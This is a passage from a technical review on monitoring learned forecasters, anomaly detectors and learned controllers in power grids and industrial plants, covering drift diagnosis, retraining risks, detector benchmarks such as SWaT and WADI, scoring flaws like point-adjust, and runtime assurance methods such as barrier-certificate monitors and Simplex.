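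Large individual customers can also increase forecast errors. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) notes that concentrating demand in a few places limits diversification, the tendency of many customers' fluctuations to cancel. Suppose 100 independent customers each use 4 MW with a standard deviation of 1 MW. Their total has a standard deviation of only 10 MW, which hardly affects the invented region's forecast errors. If one 400 MW data centre varies by the same proportion as each of those customers, its standard deviation is 100 MW, and the standard deviation of the region's forecast errors grows from 100 to 141 MW. About a quarter of hours then fall outside the old 90 percent interval, although the forecaster has not changed.

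Large customers can also stop drawing power within moments. An alert from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes several events in which large loads unexpectedly dropped by more than 1,000 MW in total, most of them in 2024 or 2025. In the invented region, such a drop would be an error of ten standard deviations, and retraining on weather and calendar data would not have prevented it.

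ERCOT has responded with a separate learned forecaster for large flexible loads, mostly cryptocurrency mines. *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* (Butler, 2025) describes models that ERCOT retrains at the start of each day. It also reports that a group of data centres approved for 2,805 MW had never drawn more than 1,397 MW, so a forecaster that used the approved figure would have predicted about twice their highest actual load. There seem to be few public figures on how much data centres add to hourly or day-ahead forecast errors.

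Most published revisions are to forecasts for years ahead, which need different monitoring. In January 2026 PJM lowered its forecast for that summer's peak by 2,564 MW, or 1.6 percent, partly because it had vetted large-load requests more strictly, according to POWER's *PJM Dials Back Near-Term Load Outlook but Maintains Steep Long-Term Growth Trajectory* (2026). A preliminary forecast by ERCOT (2026) put peak load at 278,003 MW in 2029 and 367,790 MW in 2032, but ERCOT said it believed load would grow less than this.

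A forecast of annual peaks produces one error a year, so a coverage test would take decades. Monitors can instead track how many of the promised projects start up and how much power they draw. One of ERCOT's proposed corrections uses the share of past projects that connected when expected. According to Boyd (2026), PJM plans to publish a report every May on the accuracy of the data-centre part of its long-term forecast. The report will compare earlier forecasts with actual data-centre loads, but those forecasts may include some other customers. The Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG, 2025) considers both historical data and customer-supplied figures insufficient for accurate forecasts of large loads.

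### A changed world, a broken input or a worse model

All three can produce the same rise in MAPE, but a few reruns usually separate them:

| Evidence | Broken input | Changed world | Worse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the errors | At a change in a feed or a sensor | With an outside event, or gradually | At a retraining or software release |
| Rerun with correct inputs | Errors mostly disappear | Errors remain | Errors remain |
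| Previous model version on the same inputs | Usually wrong too | Usually wrong too | Clearly better |
| Benchmark that doesn't use the suspect feed | Unaffected | Often worse at first, then recovers | Unaffected |

Every month, ERCOT publishes the average error of a backcast, which, like PJM's, reruns the forecast with the actual weather. If the day-ahead error is 3 percent and the backcast error is 1 percent, most of the error came from the weather forecast. If both are 3 percent, the engineer should look at the model or at customers' behaviour. The comparison fails if the weather station is faulty or someone has falsified the record, because the "actual" weather is then wrong.

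The measured load can also be wrong. If a large substation's meter stops reporting and the software counts its load as zero, every forecast for the region appears too high, including the benchmark forecast. This looks like a real drop in load, so an engineer should check the total against state estimation or neighbouring meters before changing any model.

An error can also have more than one cause. During a record heat wave, the weather forecast may be two degrees too low while the model has no data for such temperatures. A backcast removes the error due to the weather forecast but not the error due to the missing data.

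### When retraining helps and when it teaches a fault

Retraining is appropriate when a change is lasting and the new data describe it correctly. If a data centre has added a steady 400 MW, the model can learn the new level from a few weeks of measurements. Retraining on data from a broken input can make matters worse. If a meter reads 100 MW too low for a month and an engineer retrains the forecaster on that month, the model learns to predict 100 MW too little. Its errors against the faulty meter return to normal, the alarms stop, and operators schedule too little generation. After a technician repairs the meter, the forecasts fall 100 MW below the correct readings and the alarms start again, which makes the repaired meter look faulty.

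Frequent retraining shortens the time available to catch bad data. If a model is retrained daily, Monday's bad readings can enter its training data on Tuesday morning, before a test that needs 50 or 100 hours has raised an alarm. The checks on limits, rates of change and physical balances therefore have to run before the data reach the training program. While an alarm is open, the engineer can suspend retraining, use CUSUM to estimate when the errors began, and exclude the data since then until someone has found the cause.

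Adapting a model to a temporary change needs particular care. Obst and colleagues adjusted one French model with data from Italy, where the lockdown had begun a week earlier. On the first two days, the adjusted model had an RMSE of 1,984 MW, compared with 3,005 MW for the unadjusted model. But Italian demand recovered sooner than French demand, and from mid-April the adjusted model's error was 6.09 percent, almost twice the unadjusted model's 3.12 percent. Further fine-tuning on French data reduced the error to 1.72 percent.

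Adjusting less of a model limits the damage that faulty data can do, though it also limits the errors that new data can correct. The Kalman filter in the French study adjusted only about ten factors in each half-hour's model and left the fitted curves unchanged, yet it performed about as well as fine-tuning the whole model.

Before a retrained forecaster takes over, engineers can run it beside the old one on the same inputs and compare both on hours that neither used for training. The new model also needs its own prediction interval, because the old model's errors are a poor guide to how far the new one will miss. Collecting 200 hourly errors from the new model for this interval takes a little over eight days. Keeping the old version lets engineers return to it if conditions revert. This could have been useful in 2020, when French load returned almost to its earlier level after the restrictions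 ended.

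## Learned detectors of unfamiliar data and how well they have tested

A detector of unfamiliar data needs only the readings that have already arrived, whereas tests on forecast errors have to wait for the actual load. The detector learns from a record of normal operation, then scores each new set of readings by how far it departs from that record. The same mathematics applies whether the detector monitors a forecaster's inputs or all the signals of a plant. In the first use, it can raise an alarm before the forecast goes out. In the second, it may find faults and attacks anywhere in the plant, whether or not the plant has a learned component.

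### Distance from the training mean

The simplest score is the Mahalanobis distance, which dates from 1936. Its square is

$$D^2 = (x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

where $x$ holds the new readings, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the training data. This is the formula of the chi-squared test, with the training mean in place of a filter's prediction.

Suppose the load forecaster takes temperatures from two nearby weather stations. On July afternoons each station averages 30 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C, and the correlation between them is 0.95. One afternoon the first reports 34 °C and the second 26 °C. Each reading is only one standard deviation from its mean, but the readings differ by 8 °C, and the standard deviation of that difference is normally only 1.3 °C. The squared Mahalanobis distance, $D^2$, is therefore 40, far above the 1 percent threshold of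 9.21 for two sensors. If both stations instead report 38 °C, each reading is two standard deviations from its mean, but $D^2$ is only 4.1.

A single mean and covariance describe the normal data as one elliptical cloud. If the training record contains summer and winter but little spring, the mean lies between two clouds, and readings that hardly ever occurred score as the most normal. Engineers can fit a separate mean and covariance for each season, or score a reading by its distance to the nearest training example. With dozens of sensors, the covariance $\Sigma$ becomes hard to estimate, because some combinations of sensors barely vary in the training data and the formula magnifies any small change in them.

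### Principal components and their two statistics

Principal component analysis (PCA) deals with this by separating the directions in which normal readings vary a lot from those in which they hardly vary. The engineer first scales every sensor to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If the columns of $P$ are the $k$ directions with the largest variances $\lambda_i$, the two statistics are

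$$t = P^{\top}x, \qquad T^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{t_i^2}{\lambda_i}, \qquad \text{SPE} = \lVert x - Pt\rVert^2$$

Hotelling's $T^2$ measures how far the readings have moved along the usual patterns, and the squared prediction error (SPE) measures how far they have moved away from those patterns. Process industries have used the two together since the early 1990s, according to *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026).

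For the two weather stations, the first direction is the temperature they share, with a variance of 1.95, and the second is the difference between them, with a variance of 0.05. With only the first direction kept, the statistics are:

| Readings | $D^2$ | $T^2$ | SPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 °C and 26 °C | 40 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 38 °C and 38 °C | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0 |
| 43 °C and 43 °C | 10.8 | 10.8 | 0 |
| *Threshold for 1% false alarms* | 9.21 | 6.63 | 0.33 |

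The Mahalanobis distance raises an alarm in the first and third cases but doesn't distinguish them. The two PCA statistics show that the stations' readings are inconsistent in the first case, so a technician should check the sensors. In the third case, they show that both stations report a similar extreme temperature, which suggests a real heat wave. However, a unit error in the feed that carries both stations would also keep their readings consistent.

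### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network with two halves. The encoder $g$ compresses the readings into a few numbers, and the decoder $f$ rebuilds the readings from them:

$$h = g(x), \qquad \hat x = f(h), \qquad r = x - \hat x$$

Training on normal data adjusts both halves of the autoencoder to make the rebuilding error $r$ small. In operation, the monitor treats $r$ as a residual and raises an alarm when its squared length exceeds a threshold set from normal data. If $h$ is a single number, the autoencoder for the weather stations can encode only the shared temperature. Given readings of 34 and 26 °C, it rebuilds both as about 30 °C, leaving residuals of +4 and −4 °C.

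Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that an autoencoder whose halves are both linear is equivalent to PCA. A nonlinear autoencoder can also fit curved relations. A pump's power, for example, rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so a straight line fitted to the two leaves sizeable errors even in normal operation. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) reports a test on ten copies of a simulated chemical plant running side by side, in which each fault affected only one copy. PCA missed all three faults, while methods that allow for curved relations detected them. But a nonlinear autoencoder can also miss faults if its middle layer is too wide, because it can then learn to copy almost anything, including faulty readings, which keeps the residual small.

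Some detectors use a network to predict the next readings instead of rebuilding the current ones. The rest of the procedure is the same.

### From a score to a calibrated p-value

The thresholds in the table assume that temperatures follow a bell curve. Rebuilding errors usually follow no known distribution, so an SPE or an autoencoder score of 2 means little by itself. Conformal anomaly detection ranks the score among those of normal examples, much as conformal prediction ranks forecast errors. The engineer keeps $n$ normal examples out of the training and computes their scores $\alpha_i$. A new example with score $\alpha$ then has the p-value

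$$p = \frac{\text{number of } \alpha_i \ge \alpha}{n}$$

If four of 1,000 held-out hours scored at least as high as the current hour, $p$ is 0.004. An alarm that triggers when $p$ is below 0.01 has a false-alarm rate of about 1 percent, or about 88 false alarms a year with hourly tests, if new normal hours are exchangeable with the held-out ones.

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) used this formula with neural networks. Its p-values are slightly too low for small samples. With 127 held-out examples, as in one of the paper's experiments, 1.6 percent of normal inputs would have a p-value below 0.01. Adding one to both the count and $n$ corrects this.

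Their main test was an emergency braking system in a driving simulator. One network estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and a learned controller applied the brakes. The distance network had seen only light rain in training. Because an alarm on every low p-value would have been too sensitive, Cai and Koutsoukos combined several into one number:

$$M = \int_0^1 \prod_{k=1}^{N} \epsilon\, p_k^{\,\epsilon-1}\, d\epsilon$$

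$M$ is about 0.2 for ten p-values of 0.5 and about 180 million for ten p-values of 0.01. One version of the detector got its p-values by using an autoencoder to rebuild the same image several times with random variations, then applied a CUSUM to the logarithm of $M$. The other version took one p-value from each of the latest images.

In 92 of 200 simulated runs, the rain became heavier than in the training data. The detector missed none of these and raised between zero and two false alarms in the other 108 runs, depending on its settings. It detected the heavier rain after an average of 0.6 to 1 second. Cai and Koutsoukos searched for the best thresholds, apparently on the same runs, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic. They also acknowledge that successive images are not independent, which weakens the theory behind the second version.

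Researchers have since applied the method to process plants, at least in simulation. Blakely cites a 2026 conformal detector by Mudasir and colleagues that explicitly controls false alarms in the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulator of a chemical plant. Real plants pose a harder problem because their normal data may change after the engineer has collected the held-out examples, and the p-values are then no longer valid.

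### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

A second experiment by Cai and Koutsoukos shows that such an alarm can establish that images are unfamiliar, but not that the controller will fail on them. They tested a learned driving controller on a road where an attacker had painted black lines to mislead it. The detector flagged all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. The images were just as unfamiliar in the other 36.

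A load forecaster may likewise stay accurate on unfamiliar inputs. A temperature of 43 °C is outside its training data, but if load keeps rising with temperature as it did between 35 and 40 °C, the forecast will be close. The Mahalanobis distance measures how rare a combination of inputs is, not how much the forecast depends on those inputs, so a broken wind sensor can produce a very large distance even if the forecaster hardly uses wind.

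The reverse error is more dangerous because the detector raises no alarm when the forecasts are wrong. During the French lockdown of 2020, the temperatures and dates used in the load forecasts were normal for the season, but the load had changed. Similarly, if a 400 MW data centre opened in the invented region, the weather and calendar inputs would still resemble the training data, but the forecasts would be 400 MW too low. Only a test of the forecast errors would reveal either change.

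An alarm about unfamiliar inputs is therefore a weak reason to discard a forecast, but it does justify checking the forecast against a second one and holding more reserve capacity until the actual loads are measured. Operators of a learned controller have less time to compare outputs in this way.

### What the testbeds recorded

Most published tests of plant-wide detectors use recordings from testbeds that engineers built and attacked for security research. SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) has 51 signals, and WADI (Water Distribution) has 123 in the version that *Beyond Sharing* (2023) describes. HAI connects real control hardware to a simulation.

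| Recording | Rows of normal operation for training | Rows for testing | Share of test rows under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 495,000 | 449,919 | 12.0% |
| WADI | 784,517 | 172,801 | 5.8% |

At one row per second, SWaT contains about 15 hours of attacks. One attack lasted ten hours, so a score that counts individual time points depends mostly on whether the detector caught that attack. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a processed version of HAI with 79 signals, in which attacks make up 2.3 percent of the test points.

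Sarfraz and colleagues warn that SWaT is flawed and say researchers should stop using it as a benchmark. They also found that many papers on WADI drop some sensors without saying which or why. Removing 15 sensors raised a PCA detector's score from 0.501 to 0.655, so WADI results from different papers may not be comparable.

### Point-adjust scoring

Many published scores also depend on a rule called point-adjust, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018. If a detector flags any instant of an attack, the rule counts every instant of that attack as detected. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) gives a sensible reason for this, arguing that power-plant operators care much more about whether the monitor noticed an event than about how many instants it flagged.

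The point-adjust rule rewards guessing. Suppose a test lasts 1,000 minutes and includes one attack of 100 minutes. A program that flags 3 percent of minutes at random will flag about three during the attack and 27 outside it, for an F1 score of 0.05. It has a 95 percent chance of flagging at least one minute of the attack. If it does, point-adjust counts all 100 attack minutes as detected while the false alarms stay at 27, and the F1 score rises to 0.88. Longer attacks make it even easier to score well by guessing.

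Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that random scores could match the best published detectors under this rule. Sarfraz and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 with more methods. The table below includes GDN, TranAD and Anomaly Transformer, which are deep-learning detectors with leading published results. The range check flags any reading below the training minimum or above the training maximum.

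| Method | SWaT, point-adjust | SWaT, unadjusted | WADI, point-adjust | WADI, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.963 | 0.218 | 0.783 | 0.101 |
| Range check | 0.234 | 0.231 | 0.129 | 0.101 |
| PCA | 0.895 | 0.833 | 0.621 | 0.501 |
| GDN | 0.866 | 0.810 | 0.767 | 0.347 |
| TranAD | 0.865 | 0.799 | 0.671 | 0.340 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.560 | 0.209 |

Under point-adjust, guessing beats every detector on both recordings. Without it, PCA scores highest on SWaT, and guessing scores 0.218, about the same as flagging every instant. The range check barely improves on guessing because most attacks keep the readings within their normal range.

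Sarfraz and colleagues also trained linear models to imitate the deep ones. On SWaT, the imitation of GDN scored 0.808 and GDN itself scored 0.810, while the imitation of TranAD scored 0.800 and TranAD itself scored 0.799. Anything the deep models had learned beyond what the linear models could imitate added almost nothing to their detection of attacks in this recording.

This evidence supports the claim that the deep detectors were no better than PCA, but not that PCA is reliably better, because the differences on SWaT are small and one attack dominates the score. Sarfraz and colleagues also used the test data to choose each method's threshold, which is customary but which an operator could not do.

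Later papers give different figures for PCA. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports 0.651 on SWaT and 0.395 on WADI for PCA, and 0.832 and 0.615 for its own method. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025), a review, lists 0.879 and 0.683 for PCA, and above 0.97 on both recordings for the two leading methods. Sarfraz and colleagues found that changing only how the errors were scaled moved PCA's score on SWaT between 0.756 and 0.833. A new detector that scores 0.1 higher than one version of PCA may therefore not score higher than another version.

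### Scoring rules that resist guessing

Point-adjust is easy to fix, and *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes several variants that do so. One computes precision, the share of flagged instants that are correct, before the adjustment, so false alarms still count in full. Another gives credit only if the alarm comes within a set number of steps from the start of the attack, which suits a tank that overflows in 100 minutes. A third, PA%K, gives credit only if the detector flags at least K percent of the event.

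Researchers have proposed other replacement rules, and Lyu's *Did We Actually Fix It?* (2026) tested whether guessing also scores well under them. Lyu fed the rules scores that contained no information about the anomalies and counted how often these reached 90 percent of the best result from six real detectors. The main test covered 250 series, none of them from SWaT, WADI or HAI. With a single attempt, the meaningless scores reached this level on at most 11 percent of the series under any of the replacement rules.

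Guessing did better when only the best of several attempts counted. Researchers often report results this way, running a method from several random starting points and keeping the best run. The best of three guesses reached the level on a quarter of the series under affiliation-F1, a rule that gives partial credit for alarms near an event. Under rules based on the AUC, this took about ten guesses. The AUC is the probability that a random attack instant scores higher than a random normal one, so guessing averages 0.5. If a series has only one short anomaly, the AUC of a guess varies widely around 0.5, and the best of many guesses can be high by luck. The area under the precision-recall curve is close to the share of anomalous instants for any guess, often below 1 percent, so repetition raises it little. Even the best of 41 guesses did not reach the level on a quarter of these series under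 this measure or PA%K. Lyu recommends reporting either a single run or the number of attempts.

*Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) instead corrects a score $V$ for what guessing would earn:

$$V_{\text{adj}} = \frac{V - \mathbb{E}[V_{\text{random}}]}{V_{\max} - \mathbb{E}[V_{\text{random}}]}$$

Applying this correction to the SWaT scores in the table above changes PCA's unadjusted score from 0.833 to 0.79 and its point-adjusted score from 0.895 to −1.8, well below zero, the score for guessing.

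### When normal operation changes

A fair score doesn't show that an operator could set a usable threshold. Shi and colleagues computed half the squared Mahalanobis distance of five detectors' residuals at each instant in SWaT, WADI and HAI. They set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its distances on the training data, which should give a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

On SWaT, four of the five detectors flagged between 78 and 80 percent of normal test instants as anomalous. Three of these four still had an AUC above 0.8, so they ranked attacks above most normal readings. But normal operation had shifted so far since the training period that most normal readings also scored above the alarm threshold. A conformal p-value would probably have failed similarly, because it also compares new readings with earlier data. The fifth detector, GeCo, derives explicit process equations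 from normal data and flagged 1.3 percent of normal instants.

One remedy is to update the mean and covariance from recent data. Shi and colleagues did this with a 12-hour window that moved forward every hour and paused when alarms were frequent. GDN's AUC on WADI rose from 0.450 to 0.785, but GeCo's AUC on SWaT fell from 0.887 to 0.518. Data from a long attack can enter the window and be treated as normal, just as readings from a faulty meter can enter a forecaster's training data.

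They therefore tested a rule for when to update the reference. For each hour they took the median score, divided it by the value expected in normal operation, and then took the median over all hours. If the result was above 10, they updated the reference, and if it was below 3, they left it unchanged. The average AUC over the fifteen combinations of detector and recording was 0.809 with this rule, 0.751 without any updates and 0.759 with updates everywhere. However, the rule used the whole recording, including hours that an operator would not have seen yet. On a set of short batch processes, the rule selected 17 recordings for an update, and only 5 of them improved.

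The scoring formula also affects the false-alarm rate. For GDN on HAI, thresholds meant to allow 0.5 percent false alarms gave 2.2 percent with the Mahalanobis score and 0.5 percent with GDN's own scoring rule. The Mahalanobis score caught 72 percent of attack instants, compared with 38 percent for GDN's rule, but part of that advantage came from its higher false-alarm rate.

### A simulator and a real plant

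Until recently, the only openly available data from a chemical process came from the Tennessee Eastman simulator. *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset* (2026) notes that recordings from two university plants and one industrial process at the chemical company BASF appeared in 2025, though the BASF recordings have much less annotation. Blakely cites a benchmark by Hartung and colleagues (2026) that compared thirty methods. In that benchmark, average scores on two pilot plants were far below those usually published for the simulator, and no method was consistently best.

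Blakely, at Argonne National Laboratory in the US, asked whether the same gap appears for attacks when the false-alarm rate is fixed in advance. The study compares the simulator with a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium and has 143 signals. Software added the same kinds of disturbance to recordings from both, scaling each disturbance to the normal range of the signal it altered. The false-alarm rate was 0.1 percent, or about three false alarms a day at one test every 30 seconds. The eleven detectors included four classical ones, such as $T^2$ and PCA's rebuilding error, and two neural ones, an autoencoder and a network that predicts the next readings. The table gives the share of disturbed instants that the best detector in each group flagged when the disturbances stayed inside the plant's limits.

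| Disturbance | Simulator, classical | Simulator, neural | Plant, classical | Plant, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Small changes to set-points | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Coordinated changes that respect the physics | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Artificial oscillation in a flow | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Replay of old readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

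The neural detectors did much worse on the plant than in the simulator, and even the classical ones no longer detected the flow oscillation. The detectors' ranking carried over to the plant better than their detection rates did, although roughly 22 percent of pairs swapped order. A simulator may therefore help an engineer shortlist detectors, but not predict their detection rates on the plant.

The neural detectors' rates are low partly because they count each test during a disturbance separately. An hour-long disturbance covers 120 tests, so a rate of 0.12 means about 14 flags, compared with about one false alarm every eight hours. An operator would notice that many flags, but a rate of 0.01 means about one, which is easy to dismiss. The argument behind point-adjust has some merit here, and a fixed false-alarm rate keeps the method from rewarding guesses.

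A detector's average score can also hide the types of disturbance it misses. One classical detector, which tracks how fast signals change, had an AUC of exactly 0.5, no better than guessing, when a disturbance shifted signals by a constant amount. It scored 0.44 when a disturbance froze sensors at a fixed value, because a frozen signal changes less than a normal one. PCA separated the frozen readings perfectly because they were far from their normal level. An engineer who wants to detect both frozen sensors and sudden changes needs detectors that measure different things, even if one has a better average score.

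No detector caught the replayed readings. PIA caught replayed pressures in a simulated water network, where they conflicted with live readings from a neighbouring station. Old readings probably still fit the live ones on a plant that hardly changes from hour to hour. A deliberate attacker could also adapt to the detector, which none of Blakely's disturbances did.

Several features of the study limit how far its ranking applies. Blakely set up the neural networks once, without tuning them, compared the best of four classical detectors with the best of two neural ones, and tested the detectors on periods that were in the training data. The two processes also differ in ways other than one being real and the other simulated. Above all, 96 percent of the plant's labelled segments were steady operation, and none were start-ups or shutdowns. Blakely expects that the ranking could reverse in a plant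 that spends much of its time in transition, because linear relations fitted to steady operation fail during transitions.

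## Monitoring learned controllers and switching to a fallback

A learned controller can put a plant into transition by itself, and a detector trained under the old controller may then raise an alarm even if the change is an improvement.

Controllers are harder to compare using logged data than forecasters are, because a controller's commands change the data that follow them. A load forecast has little effect on the region's load, so an engineer can rerun yesterday's forecast with a second model and compare both with the measured load. But if a controller kept a tank between 2 and 3 m yesterday, the engineer needs a simulator to find out what another controller would have done with the same demand.

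### How feedback hides a fault

Suppose the tank's gauge reads 20 cm too low and the controller's target is 3 m. The controller pumps until the gauge shows 3 m, so the recorded level is on target but the true level is 3.2 m. Once the offset is constant, the mass balance doesn't reveal the error either, because it uses only changes in level. If instead a pipe between the pump and the tank leaks 30 cubic metres an hour, the controller raises the pump's flow from 180 to 210 cubic metres an hour and the level stays on target. Only the flows reveal the leak, because the pump now delivers a sixth more water than the town draws.

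An observer, which estimates the plant's state from a model and sensor readings, can also hide a fault, as the Kalman filter did when the tank's gauge stuck. In a simulation in *Sensor Fault Detection and Isolation in Autonomous Nonlinear Systems* (2023), the residuals shrank again after a smooth sensor fault, and the method detected the fault but could not identify which sensor had failed.

### Testing closed-loop performance

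One way around this is to score how well the whole control loop works, including the effort it takes. Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues (2026) do this in *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* for a simulated district heating system that supplies five heat loads. A predictive controller sets the temperature of the water leaving the heating station. Every five minutes, it uses a neural network to plan six hours ahead and applies the first step of the plan.

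The monitor tracks four quantities over 12-hour windows: heat generated per unit of heat demanded, the cost of generation, violations of flow and temperature limits, and total demand. The mean and variance of each give eight features. The monitor computes Hotelling's $T^2$ on all eight without first reducing them to principal components, so the statistic is the squared Mahalanobis distance from 35 days of acceptable operation.

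The features include demand because it affects which values are normal for the others. For example, a high cost is normal on a cold day but suspicious on a mild one. Mallick and colleagues did not rely on the network's prediction errors, because predictions can get worse without harming control.

They set the threshold at 15.51, which a chi-squared variable with eight degrees of freedom exceeds 5 percent of the time. They call this an informed heuristic because the features aren't normally distributed. The 35-day baseline also contains only 70 separate 12-hour windows. Even if the features were normally distributed, estimating their mean and covariance from so few windows would raise the false-alarm rate to a little over 10 percent.

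In each of three test cases, conditions changed after three days and $T^2$ rose above the threshold. In the first case, the water left the station 1 °C cooler than the controller had requested. In the second, demand moved slightly outside the range of the neural network's training data, and in the third it moved much further outside. After three days of persistent violation, a reinforcement-learning procedure began to adjust the controller's cost terms and safety margins without changing the neural network. In the first two cases, $T^2$ stayed below the threshold after eight days. The controller became more cautious and allowed smaller temperature swings, and it lost a little efficiency in the second case. In the third case, performance recovered only after the scheme refitted the network to new data.

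Three simulated runs show that the method can work, but not how often it would raise a false alarm over a year. The statistic also does not distinguish improvement from deterioration, so it would also rise if a controller suddenly became much cheaper to run. Half-day windows suit gradual losses of performance in a heating network but are too long for a tank that can overflow in 33 minutes.

### Checking a barrier certificate in operation

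A barrier certificate is a function that turns the state of a system into a number in such a way that the number's behaviour proves the system safe. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, use a version for systems with random disturbances. Their function $B$ is never negative, is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe region, and has an expected value that does not increase from one step to the next:

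$$\mathbb{E}\left[B(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t\right] \le B(x_t)$$

If all these conditions hold, the probability of ever leaving the safe region is at most the value of $B$ at the start. For the tank, $B$ might be 0.02 at 3 m and 1 at 4 m. If the controller's certificate is valid, a tank that starts at 3 m would have at most a 2 percent chance of ever overflowing.

When $B$ is a neural network fitted to samples, the condition on its expected value may fail in states that the samples missed, or everywhere after the plant changes. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) described how to monitor learned controllers and their certificates to repair both. The newer method adds a limit on false alarms that holds no matter when the engineer checks the monitor.

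The monitor bets against the condition, with an e-process like the one for forecast coverage. If $\delta_{t+1}$ is the change in $B$ over one step, the stake $M$ grows or shrinks according to

$$M_{t+1} = M_t\,(1+\lambda_t\,\delta_{t+1})$$

and the monitor raises an alarm when $M$ reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a false-alarm probability of 5 percent. It must choose the bet $\lambda_t$ before it observes the change, and the bet may not exceed $1/B(x_t)$, or the stake could become negative.

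Always betting this maximum makes the stake equal to $B(x_t)/B(x_0)$. From a start at 0.02, the monitor would then raise an alarm when $B$ reaches 0.4. From a start at 0.1, $B$ would have to reach 2, but the tank already overflows at 1. Cao and colleagues therefore adapt the bet to recent changes:

$$\lambda_t = \min\left\{\max\left(\frac{S_t}{Q_t},\,0\right),\ 100,\ \frac{1}{B(x_t)}\right\}$$

$S_t$ is a running sum of past changes, and $Q_t$ is a running sum of their squares. Both discount older values by 8 percent per step. While $B$ has been falling, the bet is zero, so the stake, including past winnings, does not change.

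The researchers simulated two systems that had valid certificates, running each from 1,000 starting states. With the constant threshold of 20, the highest alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9 percent over 400 steps, below the permitted 5 percent. For two systems with invalid certificates, the alarm rate exceeded 5 percent from 82 percent of starting states in one and 79 percent in the other. With maximum bets, those shares were 18 and 24 percent.

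They also tested what happens if an alarm stops the run. Besides the two simulated systems with invalid certificates, they used a robot arm under a learned controller, with faults such as rotated commands or a force pushing the hand.

| System | Runs with an alarm | Runs that left the safe region, no stop | Same, with a stop at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid certificate made invalid by a disturbance | 47% | 0% | 0% |
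| Certificate invalid from the start | 47% | 43% | 23% |
| Robot arm with faults | 76% | 46% | 11% |

In the disturbed system, the alarms correctly indicated that the certificate did not hold, although no run was in danger. Cao and colleagues state that the monitor detects evidence against the certificate and doesn't predict accidents. The monitor can also be too slow. In several of the robot runs, the arm left the safe region within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated to raise an alarm.

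The robot result depends on a threshold that is lower early in each run, which raises the limit on the false-alarm probability from 10 to about 27 percent. With a constant threshold, 22 percent of the runs left the safe region despite the stop. The limit also applies to one run at a time, but a waterworks operates continuously. If the pump station restarted the test every 400 minutes with a limit of 5 percent, the guarantee would still allow a false alarm every five or six days.

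### An observer for a neural controller

When an engineer knows the plant's equations and the controller's network, a monitor can calculate which commands and readings are possible. Lan, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems*, built an interval observer for this purpose. It tracks lower and upper bounds on the true state, which hold as long as disturbances and measurement errors stay within known limits.

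For the tank, the upper bound on the level would follow

$$\overline h_{t+1} = (1-L)\,\overline h_t + L\,y_t + \overline c_t + \overline w + L\,\overline v$$

where $y_t$ is the gauge reading, $L$ is the observer's gain, $\overline w$ is the largest rise from unmetered flows, and $\overline v$ is the largest error of the gauge. The term $\overline c_t$ is the largest net rise that the controller's command can cause. To find it, an optimisation program searches all the inputs the network could be receiving, given the current bounds, for the one that produces the largest command. The lower bound uses the smallest values in the same way.

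The observer's bounds provide two tests for faults. If the command that reaches the pump lies outside the range the network could have produced, there is a fault in the network's inputs or on the way to the pump. If a new reading lies outside the range predicted for it, the sensor or the plant is faulty. The observer can also confirm that the plant is safe when the whole interval lies inside the safe range. If only part of the interval does, the plant may be unsafe or the bounds may be loose.

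Lan and colleagues simulated a car that uses a neural cruise controller to follow another car. When they added a false signal to the acceleration command, the command test detected it with their bounds but missed it with the looser bounds from an earlier method. Xiang (2021) had used that earlier method for a similar observer in *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems*. Lan and colleagues then falsified the position that the car in front transmitted, by up to 5 m. The command test missed this with either set of bounds because the network's command barely changed, but the test on the measured distance detected it.

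Those results depend on very accurate sensors, with distance errors of at most a millimetre. With noisier sensors, bounds wide enough to prevent all false alarms can also hide real faults. The tank's gauge has 2 cm of noise, so a safe value for $\overline v$ would be about 6 cm. If unmetered flows can move the level by 1.5 cm a minute either way, the network's possible commands differ by 60 cubic metres an hour, and $L$ is 0.5, the interval settles at a width of 20 cm. The predicted range for the next reading extends a further 6 cm on each side. If the gauge sticks while the level rises 3 cm a minute, the observer's correction holds the residual at 6 cm, which is far inside that range, so the test never raises an alarm.

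### Simplex and the recoverable region

In runtime assurance, a monitor selects either the learned controller or a fallback to control the system, and switches to the fallback after an alarm. The best-known design is Simplex, which Seto and colleagues described in 1998 for upgrading control software on a running system. It consists of an unverified high-performance controller, a verified fallback controller, and a decision module that switches between them.

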